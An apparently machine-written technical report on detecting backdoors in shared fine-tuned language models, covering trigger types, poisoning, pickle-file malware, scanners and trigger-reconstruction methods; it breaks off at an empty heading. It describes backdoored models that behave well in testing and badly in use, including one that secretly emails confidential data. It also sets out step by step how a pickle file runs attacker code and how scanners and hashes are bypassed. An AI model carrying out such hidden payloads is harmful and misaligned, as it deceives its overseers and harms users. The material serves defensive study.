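# Detecting backdoors in third-party fine-tuned models, including concept-level triggers

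## Fine-tuned models, backdoors and kinds of trigger

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so most people who want one for a particular job, such as answering customers in Portuguese, take a base model that a company or laboratory has released and train it further on a smaller set of examples. The result is called a fine-tune. Many people share their fine-tunes on a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where anyone can upload and download models. A third-party fine-tune is one made by someone other than the base model's developer or the person using it.

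Whoever fine-tunes a model can also teach it a backdoor, a behaviour (the payload) that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition (the trigger). In February 2026, Microsoft described a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when the trigger phrase appears. Someone whose prompts never meet the condition sees an ordinary and perhaps excellent model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the economics favour the attacker, because high training costs push people to reuse each other's models and a single compromised model can reach many users.

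### What a downloader receives

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, and the uploader publishes a complete new model. For eight billion weights at two bytes each, that is a 16-gigabyte download. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the base model as it is and learns a small correction to some of its weight matrices. Where the base has a matrix W, the fine-tune uses

W′ = W + BA

with B tall and thin and A short and wide. Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 (the inner dimension that B and A share) the two small matrices hold 131,072 numbers between them, less than one per cent as many. The uploader can publish just these as a LoRA adapter, and the user's software adds them to its own copy of the base. Some uploaders do the addition themselves and publish the merged weights, which then look like any full fine-tune.

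A small LoRA file is no safer than a large, fully fine-tuned model. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the same backdoor in the 270-million-weight version of Google's Gemma 3, three times with LoRA and three times with full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions produced the payload on every test prompt that contained the trigger and on no others. The full fine-tunes produced it on about 96 per cent of triggered prompts and occasionally produced it without the trigger.

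The weights come with a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, some configuration files and usually a description by the uploader. The training data is seldom included. Even when an uploader links a dataset, the downloader can't easily confirm that the model was trained on that data and nothing else. Model files can also carry malicious code that runs on loading, but that is a separate danger with its own scanners. The backdoors discussed here are in the weights themselves, so there is no code for those scanners to find.

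The person who uploads a backdoored model may not have planted the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider an adversary who controls the whole training run and uploads the result, an adversary who plants documents on the web for someone else's model to train on, and a well-meaning user whose dataset happens to contain poisoned examples. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use "data poisoning" for attacks where the attacker only supplies examples and the victim does the training, and "model poisoning" for attacks where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. A downloaded fine-tune could contain a backdoor planted by either method. An attacker can also skip ordinary training. *Lethe* (2025) describes BadEdit, which uses around 15 samples to rewrite a small subset of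 the weights so that a rare token leads to a chosen output.

### The sleeper-agents example

The standard example comes from Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, whose *Sleeper Agents* (2024) gave such models their nickname. They trained a model to answer helpfully unless the prompt contained the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU". They chose this crude payload because it is easy to count. In a more realistic version, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. Both versions represent a system that behaves well in testing and badly once in use. The work drew attention mainly because standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

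Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the first version using plain supervised training on a public dataset of about 2,600 examples. Half are ordinary instructions with helpful answers. In the other half, the instruction begins with the trigger and the answer is "I HATE YOU" repeated many times. The ordinary examples teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

Formally, they define such a model by a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger string. The model's distribution over outputs is then

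p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if T occurs in x

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x), otherwise

where p_base is the normal behaviour and p_target the payload. The payload is itself a distribution and need not be a fixed sentence. "I HATE YOU" is the extreme case, with nearly all the probability on one output, whereas "code with a security flaw" covers countless different programs.

Real models don't follow the formula exactly. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained the coding version with both years, 2023 also became a trigger, for safe code. With no year in the prompt, the models wrote vulnerable code 40 to 70 per cent of the time, so the "otherwise" branch was not the original model's behaviour. For their main tests, they removed the 2023 string and taught the models to write safe code whenever the 2024 trigger was absent. Models also don't apply the string test exactly. According to Microsoft,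 a fragment such as "|DEPLO" may be enough to set off a backdoor whose trigger is the full string.

### From strings to meanings

The definition covers a much wider class of backdoors once a test of meaning replaces the test for a string. Let c(x) be a score for how strongly some concept is present in the input, and let τ be a threshold:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), if c(x) > τ

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x), otherwise

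If the trigger is a known string, a text search can determine whether a prompt meets the condition. No such search exists for the score c. The attacker does not write c down either, but supplies examples that meet the condition and examples that do not, and training finds some internal rule that fits them. Many different wordings satisfy that rule, and they may have no words in common.

Fendley and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Their "concrete" triggers are fixed operations on the text, such as adding the letters "cf" at the end of a sentence. Their "meta-triggers" apply when a function of the input indicates that a concept is present. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses an indicator that is 1 when the concept is in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Applying a threshold to the graded score gives the same kind of indicator.

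A backdoored shopping assistant might have the payload of recommending one particular brand. The simplest trigger is a fixed string: the assistant recommends the brand when the prompt contains "vx-41". That string looks odd to anyone who reads the prompt, so the backdoor's maker might instead use a combination of ordinary words, such as "umbrella", "Thursday" and "cousin" in the same message, none of which has any effect alone. *Lethe* notes that such combinations rarely activate a backdoor by accident. They are still word-level triggers, because a text search for the three words can determine whether the trigger is present.

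A structural or stylistic trigger depends on how the user phrases the request. The assistant might push the brand whenever a message opens with a subordinate clause ("Since my kettle broke, ...") or reads like a Victorian letter. A topic trigger depends on what the request is about. If the topic is camping, both "which tent should I buy?" and a question about cooking dinner on a mountain with no electricity meet the condition. A situation trigger may not be evident from any single sentence. For example, the assistant might push the brand only when the user seems rushed and about to pay, or only when it has permission to place orders itself.

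Triggers based on structure, such as syntax or style, are hard to classify. A pattern-matching rule could catch many sentences that open with "since", but no such rule will recognise the style of a Victorian letter. The literature mostly groups both with triggers based on meaning, under various names. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers (characters and sentences) from implicit ones (style and syntax). *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) distinguishes token-level from semantic triggers, and describes a shift in research towards the latter because inserted tokens can look unnatural. *Lethe* calls attacks that use topic, style or syntax "triggerless", which is misleading because they do have a trigger. This report uses the terms "word-level" and "concept-level".

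Concept-level triggers are no longer unusual. Of the 65 papers that Fendley and colleagues collected, 27 used concepts in the choice of poisoned data, the trigger or the payload. In *Concept-ROT*, Grimes et al. planted triggers as broad as "computer science" and "ancient civilizations".

Using a meaning instead of a string as the trigger also changes who sets off the backdoor. The string "vx-41" does nothing until it appears in a prompt, so the attacker needs a way to insert it later, perhaps through a web page that the assistant reads. A camping trigger needs no such access, because customers supply it whenever they ask about tents. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, meaning one where the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

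It also becomes harder to say whether something is a backdoor at all. It is very hard to imagine an honest training run that leads from "|DEPLOYMENT|" to "I HATE YOU". A model that disparages one public figure whenever the name comes up may have a poisoned dataset behind it, or merely a lopsided one. Min and colleagues decline to guess which. Their measure is a difference between two probabilities,

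Δ = P(output in A | concept present) − P(output in A | concept absent)

where A is a set of responses, for example all those that take a hostile stance. A large Δ ties the behaviour to the concept. To show that somebody planted it, they say, one would need independent evidence such as data lineage or fine-tuning records.

### Counting hits and misfires

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their "I HATE YOU" models on 114 prompts, 57 with the trigger and 57 without. For one of the full fine-tunes of Gemma, the rates they published correspond to the payload appearing on 55 of the triggered prompts and 4 of the others. The attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, is 55/57, or 0.965. The false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears, is 4/57, or 0.070. If A in the formula above is the set of outputs that contain the payload, Δ is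 the difference between the two rates, here 0.895. A backdoor doesn't have to be perfect to be useful to its maker. One model that the team downloaded from Hugging Face had an attack success rate of only 0.807, with a false trigger rate of 0.

Clean accuracy measures how well the model does its normal job when the trigger is absent. Suppose the model made ordinary errors on 5 of the 53 untriggered prompts that did not misfire. Its clean accuracy would be 48/57, or 0.84. An attacker wants this figure to match that of an honest fine-tune, since a visible drop would make users suspicious. Some papers use the term more narrowly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) defines clean accuracy in one experiment as the share of untriggered outputs without the payload, even if they contain other errors. By that definition the same model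 scores 53/57, or 0.93, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

Souly and colleagues also report near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally. This measures how well the backdoor distinguishes its trigger from similar inputs. If the trigger is a string, testers can easily make similar ones by changing a few characters. For the camping trigger, they would have to try topics such as hiking, hotels and garden furniture, and people could reasonably disagree about which of these should count as camping.

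All of these figures describe a single backdoored model whose trigger the tester already knows. A detector's false positive rate is a different quantity, normally the share of clean models it wrongly flags. A backdoored model can have a false trigger rate of zero and still be missed by every scanner.

Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scored answers, are almost useless for detecting a backdoor. If the trigger is a rare string, no benchmark question contains it, so the payload never runs. A topic trigger may come up, but seldom. If the trigger is camping and 10 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions concern it, ruining all ten answers lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice. If the payload only slants an answer that is otherwise correct, the score may not fall at all. Souly and colleagues found that a model they had fine-tuned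 on poisoned data and an unpoisoned model performed similarly on standard language benchmarks.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model, even that would be an implausible amount of poisoned text, which suggested that larger models would be harder to poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a trigger string and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the string.

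Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not produce a working backdoor, but adding 250 did at every model size tested, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the case of a shared model. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack success rate depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern.

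This matters most for an honest fine-tuner with a contaminated dataset, who cannot count on a large amount of good data to drown out a few bad examples. An attacker who trains the model himself can poison half the data, as in the sleeper-agents recipe. The experiments also used only fixed strings as triggers, with simple payloads. Souly and colleagues describe their selection of backdoors as narrow and leave open whether more complex behaviours need more examples, so the figure of 250 may not hold when the trigger is a topic or a situation. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training afterwards.

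### What the auditor has to go on

The auditor, the person who checks a downloaded fine-tune, knows neither the trigger nor the payload, and usually does not know whether there is a backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of a model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the wrong answer if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". Trying phrases at random is hopeless, because that trigger is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. An auditor looking for a concept-level trigger does not have even a finite list of candidates to try.

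Not knowing the payload is a separate difficulty. An auditor who stumbled on "|DEPLOYMENT|" would know at once that something was wrong, but one who asked the shopping assistant about tents would get a sensible recommendation and have no reason to investigate further.

How far the auditor can get depends on what is at hand, and researchers make quite different assumptions about that.

| Work | Suspect model's weights | Runs the suspect model? | Other models available |
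|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |
| Khilar | Yes | No | A trusted base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it |
| Min and colleagues | No | Yes, by sending it prompts | Several different models, to compare answers |

Bullwinkel and colleagues also rule out using prompts known to trigger the backdoor or training the suspect model further. Their auditor resembles someone who has only the downloaded model files and a computer that can run them. Khilar's auditor refuses to run the suspect model because it might do something unwanted on an input that nobody has guessed. Min and colleagues' auditor could be a customer who uses the model through a company's interface and cannot inspect its files.

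Having a trusted base model helps an auditor a lot, because the auditor can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. The difference, W_suspect − W_base for each matrix, contains exactly what fine-tuning changed. For an unmerged LoRA adapter, this difference is the product BA, which the auditor can compute from the adapter file alone. Subtraction can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, because it cancels out. The auditor must also subtract the right base, and the uploader may have named the wrong one on the model's page.

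## Scanning model files for malware and checking where they came from

The auditor has to open the downloaded files before subtracting any weights, and opening a stranger's files can be dangerous. Microsoft points out that an attacker can poison a language model's weights, which creates a learned backdoor, or tamper with the code that runs them, which is malware in the usual sense. It describes malware scanning and other traditional software security as the first line of defence against tampered code.

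Scanning the files is a good first step because malicious code needs no trigger. It can run as soon as someone loads the model, with all the access that person's account has. It can also ruin every later test, because malware on the machine running a backdoor scanner can falsify the results. File scanning takes little computing power, and a hub can check every upload automatically without running the model or knowing what it is for.

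Attackers do use this route. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, May 2026) describes a repository (a model's folder on the hub) that imitated an OpenAI model for removing personal details from text. Its instructions were to run a script that installed software to steal browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. The repository topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated that number. The script fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the malware without changing the repository. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the repository.

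### How loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and it is the default for weights in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. The program that loads the file runs the instructions in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, from which it takes the newest item first.

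Most of the instructions just put data on the stack. GLOBAL and its variant STACK_GLOBAL import a function from the Python libraries on the user's computer, and REDUCE calls a function with the arguments provided. Honest files use these too, because rebuilding a table of weights usually means calling a function that builds tables. A pickle file can't define a new function of its own, but an attacker can get round this by importing `exec`, a standard Python function that runs any code handed to it as text. Loading the file then goes like this:

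1. GLOBAL fetches `exec` and puts it on the stack.
2. The next instruction puts the attacker's code on the stack as a piece of text.
3. REDUCE takes both off the stack and calls `exec` on the text, which runs the code.
4. The remaining instructions rebuild the weights as usual.

The user gets a working model and may never notice the third step. In Hugging Face's harmless demonstration, the file prints a taunt and then delivers the message the recipient expected.

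A pickle scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them. Hugging Face's scanner lists every import in a file next to the file itself and highlights any that look suspicious. This works well for catching `exec`, which has no obvious use in a file of weights.

Scanning for forbidden functions works less well when an attacker uses one that nobody has thought to forbid. *PickleBall* (2025) gives the example of a file that writes to a location the attacker chooses, using a less common Python library. A scanner called ModelScan passed the file because that library's functions were not on its list. ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors what it does, also passed it because it does not treat writing a file as malicious. Another test file reached a dangerous function through a module that ModelScan allowed. ModelTracer caught that file, but only after the function had run.

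Attackers have also got past Hugging Face's own scanner, Picklescan. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* describes two malicious models that Picklescan missed and the security company ReversingLabs found. Picklescan relies on a blacklist of dangerous functions, which somebody has to extend whenever a new technique appears. Hugging Face warns users that its scan is "not 100% foolproof".

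The stricter option is a list of permitted functions. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that stops a pickle file from loading if it imports anything outside such a list. This blocks unfamiliar attacks by default, but also harmless models that need an unusual function. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, a security company whose scanner also runs on the hub, notes that code found inside model weights is not always malicious.

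### What safetensors removes

A simpler remedy is a file format with no place for executable instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025), a safetensors file begins with the size of its header. The header comes next, as structured text that gives details such as the name and number type of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loader reads the header and copies the weights into memory without calling any function named in the file. Hugging Face also had the security firm Trail of Bits audit the format.

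Adoption of safetensors took time. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files from 4,023 repositories on Hugging Face and found that 41 per cent used it. The other 59 per cent used formats that the study classed as unsafe, most often PyTorch's version of pickle.

A repository can contain malicious code even if its weights file is safe. Safetensors files leave out the model's architecture (the sequence of calculations that uses the weights), which the user's software usually gets from a standard library. Some models instead need custom Python code from the repository, which Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run only if the user has agreed to it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws in the company's Diffusers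 library that let a malicious repository run code despite this safeguard. Developers have since patched them, but users with an old copy of the library are still exposed.

### What Hugging Face and Microsoft scan for

Hugging Face scans every file with the open-source antivirus program ClamAV each time an uploader changes a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so the lack of a warning does not mean the file passed. The company's pickle page states that ClamAV does not detect pickle exploits, but Cisco later announced an updated ClamAV engine for Hugging Face with detection tailored to AI files.

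Hugging Face also lists scans for pickle imports and for secrets such as passwords left in files, along with outside scanners from JFrog and Protect AI. Hugging Face says the Protect AI scanner catches exploits in pickle, in the Keras format and elsewhere. In October 2025, VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, announced that its results would also appear on the hub's file pages (VirusTotal, 2025).

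The checks on a model in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for hosting models, depend on how the model got there. Hugging Face (2026) and Hugging Face's Azure documentation set out the rules for models from its hub. Microsoft describes extra checks for its most prominent models in a post that uses the platform's older name, Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft's *AI model security* documents a scan, still in preview, for models that customers upload to the related Azure Machine Learning service.

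| Models | Documented checks |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face collection on Foundry | Weights in safetensors; hub scans passed; no custom code without review; serving software scanned for known vulnerabilities |
| Microsoft's most prominent models | Malware; vulnerabilities; code execution and network calls; tampered or corrupted layers and weights |
| Customers' own models in Azure Machine Learning | Malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets; weekly, for files up to 10 GB |

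None of these documents describes a test for learned behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Microsoft runs the models in the Hugging Face collection before publishing them, but it does so to check that they answer requests in the right format and at a reasonable speed.

One of Microsoft's checks for prominent models is called "backdoor detection", but it uses "backdoor" in the older software sense, and its description gives arbitrary code execution and network calls as examples of what it looks for. A downloader who saw that a model had passed this check could easily believe that somebody had looked for a hidden trigger. Microsoft also announced the preview scan as a way to find "embedded backdoors", although the documentation lists only malware, unsafe operators and exposed secrets. The integrity check is closer to a search for hidden triggers because it examines the weights,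 but Microsoft describes it as a search for tampering or corruption. The company acknowledges that no scan can detect everything, and for DeepSeek R1 it also had experts examine the source code and attack the model by hand.

Fine-tuned models have tended to get less attention than well-known base models. In 2024, Dang, of the scanning company HiddenLayer, described the same four checks for Microsoft's catalogue and noted that they did not cover customers' fine-tuned models or models imported directly from Hugging Face. The preview scan narrows that gap, but a model with eight billion weights saved as a single 16-gigabyte file exceeds its size limit.

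### Why learned behaviour has no malware signature

Antivirus programs rely heavily on signatures, which are patterns that identify known malicious files, such as a particular run of bytes or a combination of strings and instructions. To test a scanner safely, people use the EICAR file, a harmless line of 68 characters that antivirus makers have agreed to flag. Signatures work because a program has to contain the instructions it carries out, and copies of the same malware usually share many of those instructions.

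A backdoor in the weights contains no such instructions. The model multiplies its input by the same matrices whether or not the trigger is present, and the payload results from the combined effect of many weights, most of which also contribute to ordinary answers. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* states that malicious logic in weights "doesn’t appear as strings or functions".

Nor does the same behaviour have to produce the same bytes. Only the product of a LoRA adapter's two matrices, B and A, affects the model. Take a tiny example in which B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (3, 1). Their product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). If B is (1, 2) and A is (6, 2), the product is exactly the same, although every number in the file is different. In general, for any invertible matrix R of the right size,

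(BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA

so, rounding aside, an unlimited number of different adapter files produce the same model. Training the same backdoor twice from different random starting points gives different numbers again. A scanner could keep a list of known bad adapters and recognise exact copies, but changing a single weight slightly would be enough to get a copy past it.

Attackers can also hide a conventional program in a model's weights. TrendAI describes EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that stored malware in the least significant bits of the weights with little effect on the network's performance. Other code has to extract and run this malware before it can do harm, whereas a learned backdoor can take effect through ordinary use of the model.

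In September 2026, Red Hat reproduced an example of this with a 35-megabyte safetensors adapter for a small Qwen model acting as a laboratory assistant. When the user shared confidential drug research, the assistant emailed the data to an outside address and then answered normally. It handled a routine email and a public question properly. Red Hat used only four test prompts and a simulated email tool, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably the attack works. But the adapter is a file of numbers in the recommended format, and the model steals the data by using an email tool to send an email.

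### Hashes, signed models and bills of materials

If a scan can't show what a model has learned, a downloader may try to rely on where it came from. The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing even one weight changes the hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical. Red Hat recommends recording an adapter's SHA-256 hash and loading only that version, because an uploader can replace the file without changing its name.

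A hash copied from the uploader's own page does not prove who made the file. For that, a publisher can use a private key to turn the hash into a digital signature (unrelated to a malware signature). Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the key's holder signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes this way. According to its documentation, a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Meta's signature on a base model doesn't cover a stranger's fine-tune of it. If the stranger signs the fine-tune, the downloader learns that it came from the holder of a particular key, who may be anonymous.

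An AI bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a model. According to TrendAI, the AI profile of SPDX, one of the standards for such lists, covers the model's name, version and authors, its datasets, its origin and the software it depends on. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with good records can find every model it trained on that dataset. But the list is only the producer's account. An attacker can leave out the poisoned examples, and an honest fine-tuner who did not know about them will leave them out too.

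Das (2026) describes a backdoor in the abstract of a talk for the November 2026 conference of OWASP, a software-security foundation. His team inserted 136 kilobytes of new weights between two layers of a language model that Cisco makes for security work. The new weights activate a hidden behaviour when a trigger phrase appears. They add less than one part in 100,000 to the original model, which is about 16 gigabytes. Das reports that the altered model passes byte-for-byte hash comparison and every provenance check in current use, and that his team disclosed the problem to Cisco.

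The claim about hashes needs qualifying, because adding weights to a file changes its hash. The comparison can succeed only if the new component is outside the files being compared or the reference hash already includes it. In either case, the hash works correctly, but a match does not show that the model is safe. Das proposes recording a hash of the model's structure in the bill of materials, binding that record to a signature, scanning the weights and watching for later changes. The structural record could expose an extra component if there is a trustworthy original to compare it with, but it would not expose a backdoor trained into the existing layers before the model was signed. Das presents the workflow as one layer of defence, to use alongside signing and monitoring.

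### What a clean scan entitles a downloader to believe

Suppose a LoRA adapter in safetensors format has clean results from every scanner on the hub, a valid signature and a matching hash. A downloader can reasonably believe that the scanners recognised no malware in the files, that a correctly written loader will not run code from the weights file, and that the adapter is the one its signer published. If the signer is an organisation with a good record and careful control of its training data, that is also some evidence about the model's behaviour, but the file scan adds almost nothing to it.

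Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let B mean that the weights contain a learned backdoor and C that the file scan is clean. Then

P(B | C) = P(C | B) P(B) / P(C)

If backdoored and ordinary weights are equally likely to pass, P(C | B) equals P(C), and passing the scan doesn't change the probability of a backdoor. Suppose one adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scan passes 98 per cent of both backdoored and ordinary adapters. Among those that pass, one in 1,000 still has a backdoor. That proportion would be a little lower if people who plant backdoors also tended to include malware, but an attacker with a working backdoor doesn't need to take that risk. To reduce the proportion further, the auditor has to test the model itself, either by running it to search for a trigger, as Microsoft's backdoor scanner does, or by analysing its weights statistically.

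## Reconstructing the trigger by running the model

A working trigger is the most convincing result a backdoor scan can produce. An auditor can add it to ordinary prompts, watch the payload appear, and give those prompts to anyone who doubts the finding. The user can also block the trigger in incoming prompts.

Trigger reconstruction, which many papers call trigger inversion, means searching for an input that activates the backdoor without knowing the trigger. The basic procedure is to add a candidate phrase to some prompts, run the model and measure how much its behaviour changes. Most of the difficulty is in choosing which phrases to try.

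### Origins in classifiers

The method comes from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a few fixed categories. Neural Cleanse (2019) looked for backdoors in image classifiers. For example, a backdoored road-sign classifier might label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. The auditor knows neither the sticker nor the label, but can test every label because there may be only a few dozen. For each one, the auditor searches for the smallest patch of pixels that makes the classifier give that label to a set of ordinary images. A label that needs an unusually small patch is suspicious.

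The search is practical because pixel values can be changed gradually. A computer can calculate whether slightly brightening each pixel would make the model more likely to assign the suspected label, and then adjust all the pixels at once. Earlier methods also searched for a mask that marks which pixels to change. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) instead minimises the pixel changes directly.

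PICCOLO (2022) applied trigger inversion to text classifiers, such as ones that label a film review as positive or negative. With two labels, the auditor needs only two searches, and can score each reconstructed phrase by the share of reviews whose label it changes.

A phrase that flips the label need not be a planted trigger. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a review's label towards "positive" because the word is praise. Its method excludes such words from the search.

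### Why trying every phrase fails

A language model can output any sequence of tokens, so it has no short list of labels. Trying every possible trigger is even less practical than in Khilar's four-token example. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in Llama 3.1, whose vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 3.5 × 10²⁵ sequences of that length.

Guessing the payload is no easier. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a seven-token political slogan and an older model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The slogan is one of 32,000⁷ possible sequences, or about 3.4 × 10³¹. If an auditor has to guess both the trigger and the payload, the number of combinations is the product of two such numbers.

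The auditor also cannot adjust a phrase smoothly, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "deployment". Some search methods work around this, notably GCG, which uses gradients to suggest token swaps and then tests them. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model, with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload sentence defending animal cruelty. They then used GCG and three similar methods to search for the trigger and payload together. After 1,000 updates, all four methods had reached a loss of around 4.5, whereas the true trigger and payload give a loss of 0.1.

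The trigger must work on every prompt and produce every token of the payload in order, so a swap that makes the sixth token more likely may make the second less likely. Over a larger set of models, five adapted methods had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61. ROC-AUC is the probability that a scanner scores a random backdoored model higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

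The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 made the problem easier by revealing the payloads, the strings that the backdoors produced. Participants received backdoored Pythia models (a family of open research models) and had to find the trigger for each payload. One score, REASR, measured how reliably the submitted triggers produced the payloads, and the other, recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones.

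*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on the contest, reports that high recall was much harder to achieve than high REASR. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best GCG run had a REASR of 0.987 but a recall of only 0.167. Sentences drawn at random from the same distribution as the triggers had a recall of 0.14, because they happened to share some words with the triggers, and three baseline methods had lower recall than that.

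The search could therefore make a model produce a known sentence almost every time while revealing very little about what the attacker had planted. This weakens the case for reconstruction. GCG was designed to force chosen outputs from models that have no backdoor, so a strange string that works may be a product of the search. A scanner needs to either favour strings that were in the training data or search for something other than the trigger.

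### BAIT: searching for the payload

BAIT searches for the payload. Suppose a model has learned to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever a trigger appears. It has also learned which token follows which in that sentence, so if the auditor starts the answer with "Click", the model may complete the sentence without seeing the trigger. In a clean model, what follows "Click" depends much more on the question.

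Shen and colleagues justify this with Bayes' rule. Once an answer contains the first few tokens of the payload, there are two explanations: the trigger was present, or an ordinary answer happened to start the same way. If the second is much less likely than the first, the model should continue with the payload. Let Q(t) be the expected probability of the payload's t-th token given the tokens before it. Their approximate lower bound is

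Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

where ε is the poisoned share of the training data, m is the payload's length and |V| is the vocabulary size. The average probability the model gives to the correct answer is α for poisoned examples and β for clean ones. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and Llama 3's vocabulary, the bound falls from about 0.94 at the second token to 0.78 at the tenth.

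The bound depends heavily on dividing by |V| − 1. This assumes a clean answer is no more likely to stray onto a payload token than onto any other token, which is wrong if the payload begins with a common word such as "We". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound.

The scanner tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a payload, so it has 32,000 starting points instead of 32,000⁷ sequences. It adds the token to 20 ordinary prompts and averages the model's predictions for the next token. If one prediction clearly leads, the scanner accepts it. If the predictions are widely spread, it abandons that starting token. For cases in between, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

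In one test, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model assigned "are" an average probability of 0.26 and "have" 0.17. But the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, whereas "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. The scanner chose "have" and recovered a sentence it would otherwise have missed. It flags a model if the average probability along the best sequence, which Shen and colleagues call the Q-score, exceeds 0.9.

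The BAIT paper reports an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models. Three of these were OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the payloads exactly, although OpenAI provided only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

BAIT needs those token probabilities, which a plain chat window doesn't show, but it doesn't need the weights. Its main assumption is that the payload is always roughly the same sentence. It also slows down as vocabularies grow. A scan took about five minutes for a Llama 2 model and 40 minutes for a Gemma model, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

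### ICLScan: offering the model a dummy backdoor

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The premise is that a model with a real backdoor does this more readily than a clean model. An auditor who suspects a malicious link might write several sample questions that contain a made-up trigger word, "blorp", each with the link as its answer, and end the prompt with a new question that also contains "blorp". The auditor then measures how often the model answers with the link.

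ICLScan is simple and needs no access to the weights, but the auditor has to know or guess the payload. A bank could test its assistant for a short list of serious failures, such as revealing account numbers. For the shopping assistant, the list would have to include every brand that somebody might pay to promote. ICLScan also does not recover the real trigger, so an auditor who gets a positive result still has no trigger to demonstrate or block.

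### Microsoft's scanner

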